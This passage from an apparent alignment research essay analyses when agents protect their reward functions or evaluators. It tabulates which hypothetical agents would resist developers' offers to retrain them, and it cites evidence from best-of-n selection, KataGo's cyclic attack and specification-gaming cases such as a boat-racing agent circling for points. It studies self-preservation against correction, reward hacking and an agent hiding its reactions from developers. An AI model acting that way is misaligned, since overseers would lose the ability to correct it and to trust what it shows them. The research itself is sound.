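Everitt and Hutter also explain when an agent will protect its evaluator. An agent that uses its current reward function, and realises that a different function would change how it acts later, has a reason to prevent most changes because they look bad under the current function. An agent that doesn't consider how its future choices might change has no such reason. An agent that predicts future rewards won't protect the reward function, because it would willingly swap it for one that gives higher rewards, but it will protect its pursuit of reward.

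Suppose several agents have each filled a warehouse with cubic zirconia, a cheap stone that looks like diamond. A jeweller tests the stones and reports the result. The developers then offer to retrain each agent to want diamonds.

| What the agent ranks plans by | After the jeweller's report | When the developers offer retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Diamonds in its model of the world | Switches to diamonds | Sees no need for it |
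| What its judges would approve of if they knew the facts | Switches if the judges would want diamonds | Accepts if the judges would want it to |
| Clear, glittering stones | Carries on | Resists |
| The score from its current reward model | Carries on, unless the report changes the score | Resists |
| What its camera shows | Carries on | Resists |

Only the first two agents made a mistake they would want corrected. The first was wrong about the stones, and the second was wrong about the stones or its judges. The other three made no mistake by their own standards, although the developers would say they value the wrong thing. Giving an agent the facts is therefore a useful test here too, unless the agent hides its reaction from the developers.

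An agent can also want to lose one of its own values, as the man with the holiday home shows. His temper conflicts with his other values, so he would welcome a treatment that removed it. Everitt and Hutter's agent has a single utility function and no other values that could conflict with it. If Turner is right that learned values are many partly independent influences, an agent might accept some corrections to its values, at least before it combines them into one goal.

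### Evidence from trained systems

The debate between Turner and the critics rests mostly on thought experiments, but some results in trained systems bear on it. In best-of-n selection, nothing aims at high evaluations, yet Yu and colleagues found that choosing from a large number of answers led to worse ones with the evaluator they tested. Selection alone was enough to find the evaluator's errors, which supports Shah. Gui and colleagues found few such declines with other evaluators, so the harm depends on the evaluator and how wide the search is, which supports Byrnes.

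KataGo comes closer to an agent that plans by its own evaluator. More search made it harder to beat with the cyclic attack, because the search could reach positions where the trouble was obvious. Jenner's planner has no such check before it acts. KataGo therefore shows that planning with a flawed evaluator can work when the search itself reaches better evidence, but it offers little guidance on plans whose value nobody can check.

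Everitt and Hutter also collect cases in which training rewarded the wrong thing. An agent in a boat-racing game learned to drive in a small circle, hitting the same targets for points and crashing into other boats, instead of finishing the race. Another agent let itself die at the end of a game's first level to avoid the harder second one. These cases are good evidence for Shah's worry that developers may instil a value slightly different from the one they intended. They reveal little about errors that agents find in imagination, because these agents found their strategies by trial and error.

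A direct test of Turner's claim would need an agent that understands its own evaluator's weaknesses before it has exploited them. Foster suggests a way to find out what an agent cares about, using a video game in which the agent has learned to reach a coin that is always at the right-hand end. If the experimenter moves the coin, an agent that cares about the coin will follow it, while one that cares about the right-hand end will not. For a planning agent, the experimenter could describe a plan that would get a very high rating but produce no diamonds, and check that the agent predicts both results. An agent like value-child should reject the plan, and one like evaluation-child should accept it. The experimenter could then offer a much wider search and see whether the agent refuses that too.
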